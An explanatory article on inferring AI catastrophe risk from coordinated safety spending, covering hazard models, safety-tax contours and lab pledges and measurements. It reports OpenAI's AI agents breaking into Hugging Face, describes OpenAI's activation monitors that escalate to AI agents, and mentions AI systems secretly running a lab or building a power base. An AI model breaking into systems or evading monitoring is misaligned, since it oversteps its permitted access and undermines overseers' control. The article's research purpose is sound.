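# Estimating AI risk from coordinated spending on safety

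## What it means to infer risk from safety spending

Estimating AI risk from coordinated spending on safety means working out how likely an AI catastrophe remains once developers or governments have jointly committed a given amount of money, staff or computing power to preventing one. Most attempts come from economists and forecasters, and not all of them consider the same catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University considers an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers human extinction, whether people cause it with AI or an AI system causes it alone.

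Suppose the leading AI companies agree to spend a fifth of their compute (the chips, data centers and electricity they use) on safety research. The remaining chance of catastrophe also depends on whether the commitment turns into actual safety work, whether that work produces protection, and whether the protection is enough for AI systems as capable as the companies will have built by then.

A commitment to fund safety can fail to produce safety work because "safety research" is loosely defined. Inspectors can detect and count compute, but they have a harder time telling safety research from capability research, which makes models stronger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that honest safety research can also advance capability.

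The least supported step in the inference is estimating how much protection safety work produces. Gan states that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan finds this hopeful, but a regulator can't get a figure from it. Anyone who estimates risk from spending has to assume a value for the productivity of safety research or fit one to somebody's judgment.

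Protection also has to keep up with capability, so two labs could keep the same promise and end up with different risks, depending on where they get the fifth of their compute. If a lab takes it from customers, stronger models arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes it from capability research, they arrive later, and safety researchers have more time to prepare for each one.

### From hazard to probability

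The models that put numbers on this mostly work with a hazard: the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because a catastrophe can happen only once, and each month's hazard applies only to the cases in which everyone has survived so far. If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of surviving is e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

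P = 1 − e^(−H).

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same formula for the survival of civilization. H is the area under the curve of hazard against time.

The formula matters because safety research, in these models, directly reduces the hazard H and lowers the probability of catastrophe only through it. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.386, and halving H lowers the probability to 50 percent. (Halving H takes the square root of the survival probability, which here rises from 0.25 to 0.5.) A 25 percent probability corresponds to H = 0.288, and halving H lowers the probability to about 13 percent. The same proportional cut in hazard therefore removes 25 percentage points in the first case and fewer than 12 in the second, although the probability falls by only a third in the first case and by almost half in the second. When the probability is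 low, halving the hazard roughly halves the probability too, so a 5 percent risk falls to about 2.5 percent.

An estimate of the remaining risk therefore needs a starting risk, and the available starting risks are judgments. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. It covers full-speed development from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent in 2022, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan. These figures cover different periods and slightly different events, which may explain part of the disagreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that risk assessment is subjective.

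### Risk from time and risk from progress

Spending on safety often goes together with slowing down, which adds risk that is easy to miss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* popularized a distinction between state risk, which comes from being in a situation, and step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Asteroids are the standard example of state risk, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses them too. Without any effort to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

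For AI, state risk accrues with the time spent at a capability level. A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions, or to fall into the wrong hands, and every extra month adds more of them. Step risk accrues with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model means creating something whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan separates the two by adding up hazard over capability levels instead of months. Leaving out any protection from safety research,

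H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here F is the capability level, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that level, t′(F) is the months spent per unit of capability gained there, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Speed appears only in the first integral, so a slower path, which makes t′(F) larger, raises state risk but doesn't change step risk.

The case for slowing down depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers take ten months to cross some range of capability, at a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and that the crossing carries a step hazard of 0.1. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, a probability of 18 percent. If they take twenty months instead and learn nothing on the way, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, or 26 percent, so the delay increases the risk. But if researchers have learned enough to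 halve both hazards throughout by the time the crossing begins, the cumulative hazard over twenty months is 0.15, or 14 percent.

A full pause stops step risk for as long as it lasts, but state risk continues at the level already reached. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a delay that only changes the date of a dangerous experiment leaves its risk unchanged, while never running the experiment avoids the risk. They also warn that a standstill is not safe in a world that already has a risky technology, because stopping forever means living with its hazard forever, which makes survival impossible in the long run.

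It is unsettled how much of AI risk is state risk and how much is step risk. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. In a numerical scenario, Gan assumes that the hazard is split equally between the two. The larger the share of state risk, the more safety research has to achieve each month for a slower pace to reduce total risk.

### Three meanings of implied risk

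The risk "implied" by a level of spending could mean the risk that would result from spending that much. The question about a fifth of compute uses this sense. Answering it requires estimating how much safety work the commitment would produce, how much protection that work would provide, and how probable the harm would then be. Each estimate depends on an assumption.

One can also run the same chain backwards, by choosing a tolerable risk and working out how much spending would keep within it. *Safety tax functions* covers both directions using risk contours, which are lines joining all the combinations of capability and safety investment that carry the same risk. The contours can be used to find the spending that a fixed risk tolerance requires as capability grows, or the risk that results from the spending one expects the world to manage. Jones allows for some risk that no amount of money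 can remove, so the backward calculation has no answer if the tolerable risk is lower than that.

The remaining meaning concerns belief: how large would a spender have to think the risk is for this spending to be rational? Jones gives a condition for the best level of spending that makes the calculation possible:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

A society spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk. The effectiveness of that spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk that remains at that level of spending is δ. The value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is V. Jones puts V at around 180 by dividing the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life by average consumption of $56,000 a year.

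Jones starts from the risk and solves for the spending, but the same equation can be solved for the risk. Suppose a society spends 1 percent of its income on safety and V is 180. If η is 0.01, the spending is rational for people who believe the remaining risk is about 0.6 percent. If η is 0.001, they must believe it is about 6 percent. A modest budget is therefore consistent with believing either that the danger is small or that it is large but spending does little to reduce it, and we can't tell which without knowing how effective the spenders think their safety research is.

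Believed risk and resulting risk can move in opposite directions. A lab that quadruples its safety budget after an alarming test probably believes the danger is greater than it had thought, but the extra spending, if it works, makes the danger smaller than it would otherwise have been. Someone drafting an agreement needs to know the resulting risk or the required spending, whereas the believed risk is evidence about the spender.

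### A fifth of what?

Safety spending is measured in different units. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets. Jones measures spending as a share of GDP. These figures cannot be compared directly, so the largest percentage is not necessarily the most ambitious.

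Two ratios recur in the literature. The safety share is the fraction of a lab's total compute that goes to safety research. The safety tax is safety investment divided by capability investment, so a 10 percent tax means 10 cents on safety for each dollar on capability. Gan assumes a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Converting that split, and two ways of raising the safety share to a fifth, takes only division:

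| Capability / safety / customers | Safety share | Safety tax, in compute | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 (Gan's assumption) | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 50 / 20 / 30 (customers give up compute) | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| 35 / 20 / 45 (capability research gives it up) | 20% | 57% | 36% |

A promise of a fifth of all compute could thus fall short of a third of the research total or exceed it, depending on who gives up the chips. These conversions cover only compute, but a lab also pays salaries. If safety research needs more people and fewer chips than capability research, its share of the money will be higher than its share of the compute. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but that number can't be converted to a share of compute without knowing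 how much compute each employee will use.

Spending expressed as a share of GDP also needs to be converted to dollars. If the leading labs together spent $300 billion a year on compute (a round number for illustration), a fifth of that would be $60 billion, or 0.2 percent of a $30 trillion economy. One percent of GDP would be $300 billion, five times as much, even though it sounds like less than a fifth of compute spending.

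Gan assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. A fixed amount of compute would instead shrink as a share of the total, from a fifth today to a twentieth one year later.

### Why the commitment has to be joint

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why a lab might not raise its safety spending, even if its leaders would like to and could do so alone. When finishing first brings a large reward, a lab that cuts its safety work moves faster and is more likely to win. Its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, their positions in the race are roughly unchanged, but their systems are more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem: everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, but each expects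 to gain by not cooperating.

Gan (2026) likewise argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a lab keeps the commercial gain from moving faster but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds, because a catastrophe that starts at one lab ruins all of them.

Because hazards add, the arithmetic is simple. Let three labs each contribute a cumulative hazard of 0.1, for a total of 0.3 and a 26 percent probability of catastrophe. If one lab halves its own contribution, the total is 0.25 and the probability 22 percent. That lab has paid the whole cost and lost ground, while its rivals enjoy the same four points of extra safety for nothing. If all three halve their contributions, the probability is 14 percent, and none has lost ground to the others. (The example assumes that rivals do not react to the lone lab and cannot use its safety findings. Either could change the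 numbers.)

Coordination binds the leading developers to a commitment, so none of them gains by spending less on safety. It also changes what one can infer from a budget. A lab in a race may spend little on safety even though its leaders believe the risk is high, because they expect to fall behind if they spend more. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that governments face a similar problem: a country that restrains its own labs exposes itself to a rival's progress, while mutual restraint can leave both countries better off.

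All of this depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers do better than pioneers in many markets, but their analysis assumes the more pessimistic case, in which AI developers gain at least a moderate advantage from being first. They also point out that labs could cooperate on safety by all keeping to an agreed level of investment in it, while still racing each other in research and development.

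## Risk contours on a graph of capability and safety investment

*Safety tax functions*, a short post by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt from October 2024, gives the plainest version of the idea that risk can be estimated from a coordinated level of spending. It contains no data, and its curves are sketches of how a dangerous technology might behave. Cotton-Barratt wanted to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety. Some people speak of solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend), after which spending can stop. Others speak of paying a safety tax, which suggests spending a constant fraction of resources forever.

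### Problems solved once and problems that keep growing

Both are special cases of one function. Let C be the capability of the technology and S the safety level that averts the danger at that capability. For some problems, S rises until somebody finds a solution and then levels off. Cotton-Barratt's examples are error-correcting codes, which solve the problem of noisy signals, and fire-resistant building materials. For others, such as computer security, S keeps rising with C because every advance in the underlying infrastructure creates new ways to attack it. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little, and particular security holes can often be fixed completely, even though security as a whole cannot.

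Capability (C) and safety (S) have no obvious common unit, so the graph plots both by their inputs. C = 10 is the capability expected from ten units of work, in dollars or researcher-months, and S uses the same unit. The safety tax is the ratio S/C. Both quantities are totals to date, so the tax can differ a lot from the ratio of safety to capability spending in a single year. If a permanent solution takes 5 units of work and nothing afterwards, the tax is 50 percent at C = 10 and 0.5 percent at C = 1,000.

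Both axes are logarithmic because investment in a technology can grow by orders of magnitude. Linear axes would also make taxes near 100 percent look normal. If safety investment S is capability investment C times a tax τ, then log S = log C + log τ, so every constant tax is a 45-degree diagonal. If the curve of required safety stays below the 10 percent diagonal, a steady 10 percent tax is always enough. The last version of the graph puts the tax on the vertical axis, so the diagonals become horizontal lines.

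### The peak in the required tax

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the difficulty of coordinating on enough safety depends mostly on how high the required tax ever gets. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to maintain, whereas safety investment of 1,000 times capability investment would take very serious coordination. He ranks the suddenness of the peak next, then its duration, since people may accept a one-off effort more readily than a long one. He ranks the long-run level of the tax last, but it still matters because competitive pressure will eventually have had time to work against whatever tax remains.

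A sudden peak is harder than it looks on the graph. Suppose capability stands at 10 and the required tax is 10 percent, so S = 1. A breakthrough takes capability to 12, where the required tax is 50 percent, so S has to be 6. Developers have added two units of capability work and now owe five units of safety work, which makes more than 70 percent of the new work safety work. In general the safety needed for one more unit of capability is

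dS/dC = τ + C × dτ/dC,

which exceeds the tax whenever the tax is rising.

He expects the tax to peak somewhere in the middle because a weak technology needs little protection, and a mature one, with nothing important left to discover, requires spending only on safe operation. Before maturity, the tax also includes safety research that nobody has done yet. There could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if researchers finish the safety work before they finish making the technology efficient.

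In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) places the peak for AI at mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. Systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning would struggle to build their own power base or secretly run a leading AI lab. He expects researchers, many of them AI systems, to have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning smarter systems by the time strong superintelligence arrives. In between, AI may automate capability research well before safety research, partly because capability gains are easier to score. He says he is not very confident in any of this.

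One reader, Will Aldred, questioned the claim about strong superintelligence. He saw only a 30 or 40 percent chance that such a system, even if it tried to do what people wanted, would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe through a philosophical mistake. Cotton-Barratt replied that designing safer systems takes a weaker skill, reasoning well about empirical questions that nobody can test yet, and that developers could train for it.

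### Reading a contour both ways

Some risk always remains, and more investment can reduce it, so *Safety tax functions* replaces the single curve dividing safe from unsafe with a family of risk contours. The contour for a tolerable level of risk shows the tax needed at each level of capability. If one starts instead from the tax one expects the world to pay, a horizontal line at that height shows the risk at each level of capability by where it crosses the contours.

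The horizontal line representing a constant commitment will usually cross several risk contours, so the risk changes as capability grows. In a landscape with a peak, risk rises as capability approaches the peak and falls beyond it. Cotton-Barratt deliberately leaves open what a "risk level" refers to.

### An illustration with numbers

The post has no equation for the contours, so the following one is purely an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to AI:

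H = k·C^ε·S^(−β).

H is the cumulative hazard over the time the world spends around capability C, so the probability of catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−H). The hazard rises by about ε percent for each 1 percent increase in capability investment and falls by about β percent for each 1 percent increase in safety investment. The constant k sets the overall level of danger.

Substituting S = τC gives

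H = k·C^(ε−β)·τ^(−β).

If the tax stays constant, only C^(ε−β) changes, so the hazard stays constant as capability grows only if ε = β. If ε is larger, a constant tax buys less and less safety. Solving for the tax that holds the hazard at a chosen H gives

τ = (k/H)^(1/β)·C^((ε−β)/β).

Take ε = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose that a 10 percent tax leaves a 10 percent risk at C = 1. The hazard there is 0.105, which fixes k at 0.033. Under the same tax, the hazard is √10 times as large at C = 10, or 0.333, and ten times as large at C = 100, or 1.05. Those are probabilities of 28 and 65 percent. Keeping the risk at 10 percent would take a tax of 100 percent at C = 10, which means half of all investment, and 1,000 percent at C = 100. Other exponents give very different answers from the same starting point:

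| ε | β | Risk under a 10% tax, C = 10 | Risk under a 10% tax, C = 100 | Tax for 10% risk, C = 10 | Tax for 10% risk, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28% | 65% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Depending on the row, a promised 10 percent tax implies a risk of anywhere from 1 to 65 percent at C = 100. All four rows give the same risk at C = 1, so even a perfect estimate of today's risk would not be enough to determine which row applies.

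An intermediate commitment, such as a 50 percent tax at C = 10 in the first row, leaves a risk of 14 percent. A world that had a tax of only 10 percent up to that point would have S = 1. It would need nine more units of safety work to get back to a 10 percent risk, almost as much as the ten units it had spent on capability in its whole history.

Each of these risks applies to a single level of capability, and a world that passes through all three levels faces all three risks. If C = 1, 10 and 100 represent successive eras with the hazards in the first row, the total hazard is 1.49 and the probability of catastrophe at some point is 78 percent.

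The formula also cannot produce Cotton-Barratt's peak in the required tax. With fixed exponents, every contour is a straight line on the logarithmic graph, so the required tax always rises, always falls or stays constant. A peak requires ε to be larger than β at first and smaller later, perhaps because advanced AI makes safety work far more effective. Exponents estimated from the years before the peak would then be wrong for the years after it.

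### Where this kind of formula comes from

Economists who study growth and existential risk use hazard functions of this type. The closest match is in a 2019 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. There the hazard rate is δ·C^ε·H^(−β), where δ is a constant, C is total consumption and H is safety goods, such as pollution control or laboratory protection. C and H are amounts produced per year, whereas Cotton-Barratt adds up investment over time. Aschenbrenner finds that if society keeps a fixed share of its workers and scientists working on safety, the hazard rate eventually grows at (ε − β) times the economy's growth rate. The hazard rate then falls to zero if β is larger than ε, settles at a constant if they are equal, and grows without limit if β is smaller.

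He had little evidence about which case is real. Output and technological risk both seem to have grown manyfold over the past century, while efforts to reduce existential risk went from roughly none to some. If the share spent on safety rose and the risk rose anyway, ε must be larger than β. But he had no good data on safety spending, and the trend covers nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI. He used ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 for a simulation but did not intend them as a formal calibration. These are the exponents in the second row of the table, where a constant tax looks much less dangerous than in the first row.

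In Aschenbrenner's model, the exponent in the equation for the required tax, (ε − β)/β, also determines whether safety can keep up. The hazard keeps rising, even with nearly everyone working on safety, if the exponent is larger than the percentage by which new ideas raise output per person when the population grows by 1 percent. He cites estimates of this percentage from 0.5 to 2. With ε = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so catastrophe would be inevitable in his model at the low estimate and avoidable at the high one.

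The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner has a different hazard function, δ·A^α·x^β, with no term for safety spending. A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction of A that it does consume. Society can lower the hazard rate by consuming less than it could. Since consumption is C = Ax, the hazard rate equals δ·A^(α−β)·C^β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so society becomes safer if it holds consumption fixed while technology advances.

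Sacrificing a constant share of consumption still isn't enough, because the hazard grows as A^α when x is fixed. To keep the hazard constant, x must shrink as A^(−α/β). With the simulation's values of α = 1 and β = 2, a society that kept all of its potential consumption before a tenfold advance in technology could keep only 32 percent afterward.

The two forms give very different results when spending is very low. The power law in S makes catastrophe certain when safety investment is zero, even if the technology is weak. Under the 2024 function, a society that sacrifices nothing faces a finite hazard, and sacrificing nothing can be rational for a long time, which the authors call potentially unappealing.

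### Why contours bunch together or spread apart

In the illustrative formula, the spacing of the contours depends on β. Halving the hazard at a given capability requires 2^(1/β) times as much safety investment, which is four times as much for β = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as much for β = 2.

*Safety tax functions* relates the spacing of the contours to how well people understand the problem. If they understand it well, extra safety comes mostly from redundancy, and the contours are close together. For example, if independent backups each fail one time in ten, adding a second cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a third cuts it to 0.1 percent. If people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be the case for AI, the contours are far apart.

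An earlier essay by Cotton-Barratt, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, contains a model that makes this precise. A problem has a difficulty D, and people solve it once their total effort reaches D but not before. If all they know is that D lies between x and y, with equal chances for each order of magnitude, then the chance of having solved it after effort z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of effort within the range therefore adds the same chance of success.

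Suppose failing to solve the safety problem means catastrophe. If people know that D lies between 100 and 200 units, the risk is 90 percent at 107 units and 10 percent at 187, so multiplying investment by 1.7 crosses most of the contours. If they know only that D lies between 1 and 10,000, the same contours are at 2.5 and about 4,000 units, so crossing them takes a 1,600-fold increase. The problem could be equally hard in both cases.

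Working on the problem can bring the contours closer together, though it may also show that the problem is harder than expected. Suppose people in the second case spend 100 units and know they have not succeeded. They then know the difficulty lies between 100 and 10,000 units. The factor separating the 90 percent and 10 percent contours drops from 1,600 to 40, but the investment that gives even odds rises from 100 units to 1,000.

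This only works if people can recognize success. An AI system that behaves well in every test may be safe, or the tests may have missed something. Failure can be ambiguous too. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who tries approaches of unknown quality, where a failure may mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. If safety researchers can't tell which, the contours may stay spread out through years of work.

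The essay's model also assumes that the problem has a solution. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can make systems of a given capability safe, the 5 percent contour never reaches that capability, and staying on the contour requires building less capable systems.

### What two axes leave out

One limit Cotton-Barratt lists is that neither capability nor safety is really a single number. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) has since proposed something close to one for capability. It argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text it has not seen. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8.

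In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the measure but points out that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages. Two models at the same point on an axis based on this measure could need very different amounts of safety work.

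Measuring capability by inputs also has a problem, because the same work can achieve more over time. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

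Suppose each dollar of capability work achieves twice what it used to. With ε = 1 and β = 0.5, holding risk constant at a given level of spending then requires four times the tax. If AI also doubles the productivity of safety work, the required tax still doubles, because the same spending produces more capability and the required tax rises with capability.

Safety investment is just as hard to reduce to one number, since its effect depends on where developers apply it. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) calculates that making 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions 100 times as expensive adds only about 10 percent to the total cost. If those few actions carry most of the catastrophic risk, this 10 percent tax could reduce risk as much as a much larger tax applied evenly to all actions. Gooen concedes that the risk might be spread across too many actions for this to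 work, though he doesn't expect it to be.

A single graph also leaves out differences between developers. The leading systems may need to meet higher standards than the minimum for everyone, and the danger may depend on how far ahead the leader is. Even when labs are equally capable, the risk can vary at the same average tax. Suppose two labs are at C = 10 in the illustrative formula and share no safety work. If both pay a 100 percent tax, their hazards add up to a 19 percent risk. If one pays 190 percent and the other 10 percent, the average tax is the same but the risk is 34 percent.

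The order and timing of safety work also matter. Researchers may be unable to start some kinds of safety work until they have sufficiently capable models to study, and some lessons take time to absorb. A lab that spent its safety budget early might therefore be at a low-risk point on the graph without having done the work its newest model requires.

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, treats delay as a separate alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His team took about nine months of largely sequential work to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. A later model took about three months because the tools and data were already in place. He warned that more capable models would eventually need new techniques, so the time savings might not last.

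The graph also doesn't show how fast the world moves along it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner account for speed by multiplying their hazard function by the rate of technological progress raised to a power ζ. With ζ = 0, all the risk is state risk, and with ζ = 1, all of it is step risk. With ζ = 2 and policy fixed, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard of crossing a given range of technology. Gan tracks time explicitly in a calibrated model of safety compute.

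Finally, adding up all investment combines the cost of research with the cost of running systems safely. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this in a footnote and expects the two to be linked closely enough in practice. But they behave differently. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and that most of this would have been the same for a model ten times smaller or larger. A safety method that generates two answers and keeps the better one doubles the computing cost of every use. Ten units of safety investment could be nine of research and one of running costs, or the reverse. Other labs could use the research without paying for it again, but each would have to pay its own running costs.

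## What has been pledged for safety, and what is spent

All of these calculations start from an amount of safety investment, but nobody outside the real companies knows well how much they invest. One lab made a numerical pledge in 2023, a group of scientists called for a much larger share in 2024, and another lab measured its own safety compute for a single week of 2026. Almost no two of the published figures use the same denominator.

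### The 2023 pledge and the 2024 call

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it compute. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint describes the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power. Gan describes a narrower promise of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years, for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

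That is a fixed amount, and OpenAI's total has grown since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years while its total tripled annually, the pledge would equal 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 times the first year's total, and OpenAI's overall compute would equal 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times that total. The pledge would then be 2 percent of the compute OpenAI uses over the period, and 0.7 percent in the final year. If the promise meant a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four years, it would be 0.5 percent of the four-year total.

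Spending is only a stand-in for compute here. Chips provide more compute per dollar each year, which would lower the share. However, "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise it.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, and Sutskever and Leike left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarizes a New Yorker profile of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, reports that the company disbanded safety-focused teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures. None of this proves that OpenAI broke the pledge, since other groups could have used the compute for the same purpose. But the pledge's four years run until 2027, and the team whose chips an outsider might have asked about no longer exists.

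In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called in the journal Science for a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money, so it includes salaries, and the budgets leave out the cost of serving customers. The proposal covers a broader range of work than OpenAI's pledge, because "ethical use" can include work on bias or privacy that has little to do with losing control of an AI system. If the rest of the budget is capability research, a third of the budget is a safety tax of 50 percent. The AI Futures Project has since proposed that at least 25 percent of compute go to safety research, which is a roughly similar share, but of compute rather than money.

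### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

A second 20 percent figure from OpenAI, unrelated to the first, appeared in August 2026. After the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training and introduced new monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute overhead.

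Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent overhead is extra compute on top of the inference (running a trained model) that OpenAI monitors, and that it varies a lot with the workload. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity at each token (a fragment of text) and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and during evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also monitors every use of its stronger Astra model. Xataka's headline nevertheless presents the 20 percent as the share of resources that AI companies devote to alignment. If a lab monitored a quarter of its compute, a 20 percent overhead would add 5 percent to its total.

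In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no figure. He also argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what he called first steps towards voluntarily following a framework he wants to see in law. More than 100 Anthropic employees are now moving to safety and security projects, including some of the company's senior technical team leaders, according to Mathur. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. The new work covers alignment, security, monitoring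 and safeguards.

Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay may well be the most expensive of the steps, but it isn't counted in any safety share because nobody spends the compute on safety.

Anthropic took these steps unilaterally and hopes to formalize them over time, so for now it could reverse them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in its 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened earlier commitments to safety measures, as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports. Those commitments concern safety measures in general, so the finding doesn't show that safety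 budgets fell.

### Six percent of one week's research compute

The best measurement of actual spending is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, which covers July 13 to 20. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development that week, and about 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

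Devoting 6 percent of research compute to safety amounts to a safety tax of 6.4 percent, measured as the ratio of safety compute to all other research compute. Bengio's third would be a tax of 50 percent, nearly eight times as high, but it is a share of budget rather than compute. Comparing the two probably overstates the critics' case. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

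A single week may also be unrepresentative because safety's share of compute depends on whether a large training run is under way. Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a large frontier model. If Anthropic used 100 units of research compute in the sample week, 6 of them for safety, and then started a training run that used another 50, safety's share would fall from 6 to 4 percent even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

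The 12 percent safety share for AI-driven work is harder to interpret. If that work is part of the research total, it can have used at most about half of the compute, because 12 percent of half accounts for the entire 6 percent that went to safety. If it used a quarter, the safety share of everything else was 4 percent. If the 12 and 4 percent shares stay the same while AI takes over more of the research, Anthropic's overall safety share will rise without anyone deciding to devote more compute to safety.

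Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The current numbers cover one week at one lab and rely on that lab's own classification. They also lose precision when retold. Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. Readers would mistake that for a range, and for a share of all the company's chips.

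### Counting people and papers

Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, tried to count safety staff instead. The Bloomberg columnist had asked for the count after the labs declined to provide their own numbers. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

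The count is deliberately broad. It includes people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty programs (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. It also covers work on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which matters but isn't aimed at preventing the catastrophes in the risk models.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was embedded across its key teams and that the figure of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since a public profile rarely shows what somebody works on. But only a very large error would change the overall picture. For a third of the employees at these labs to be working on safety,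 Glass.ai would have to have missed nine out of ten of those who do.

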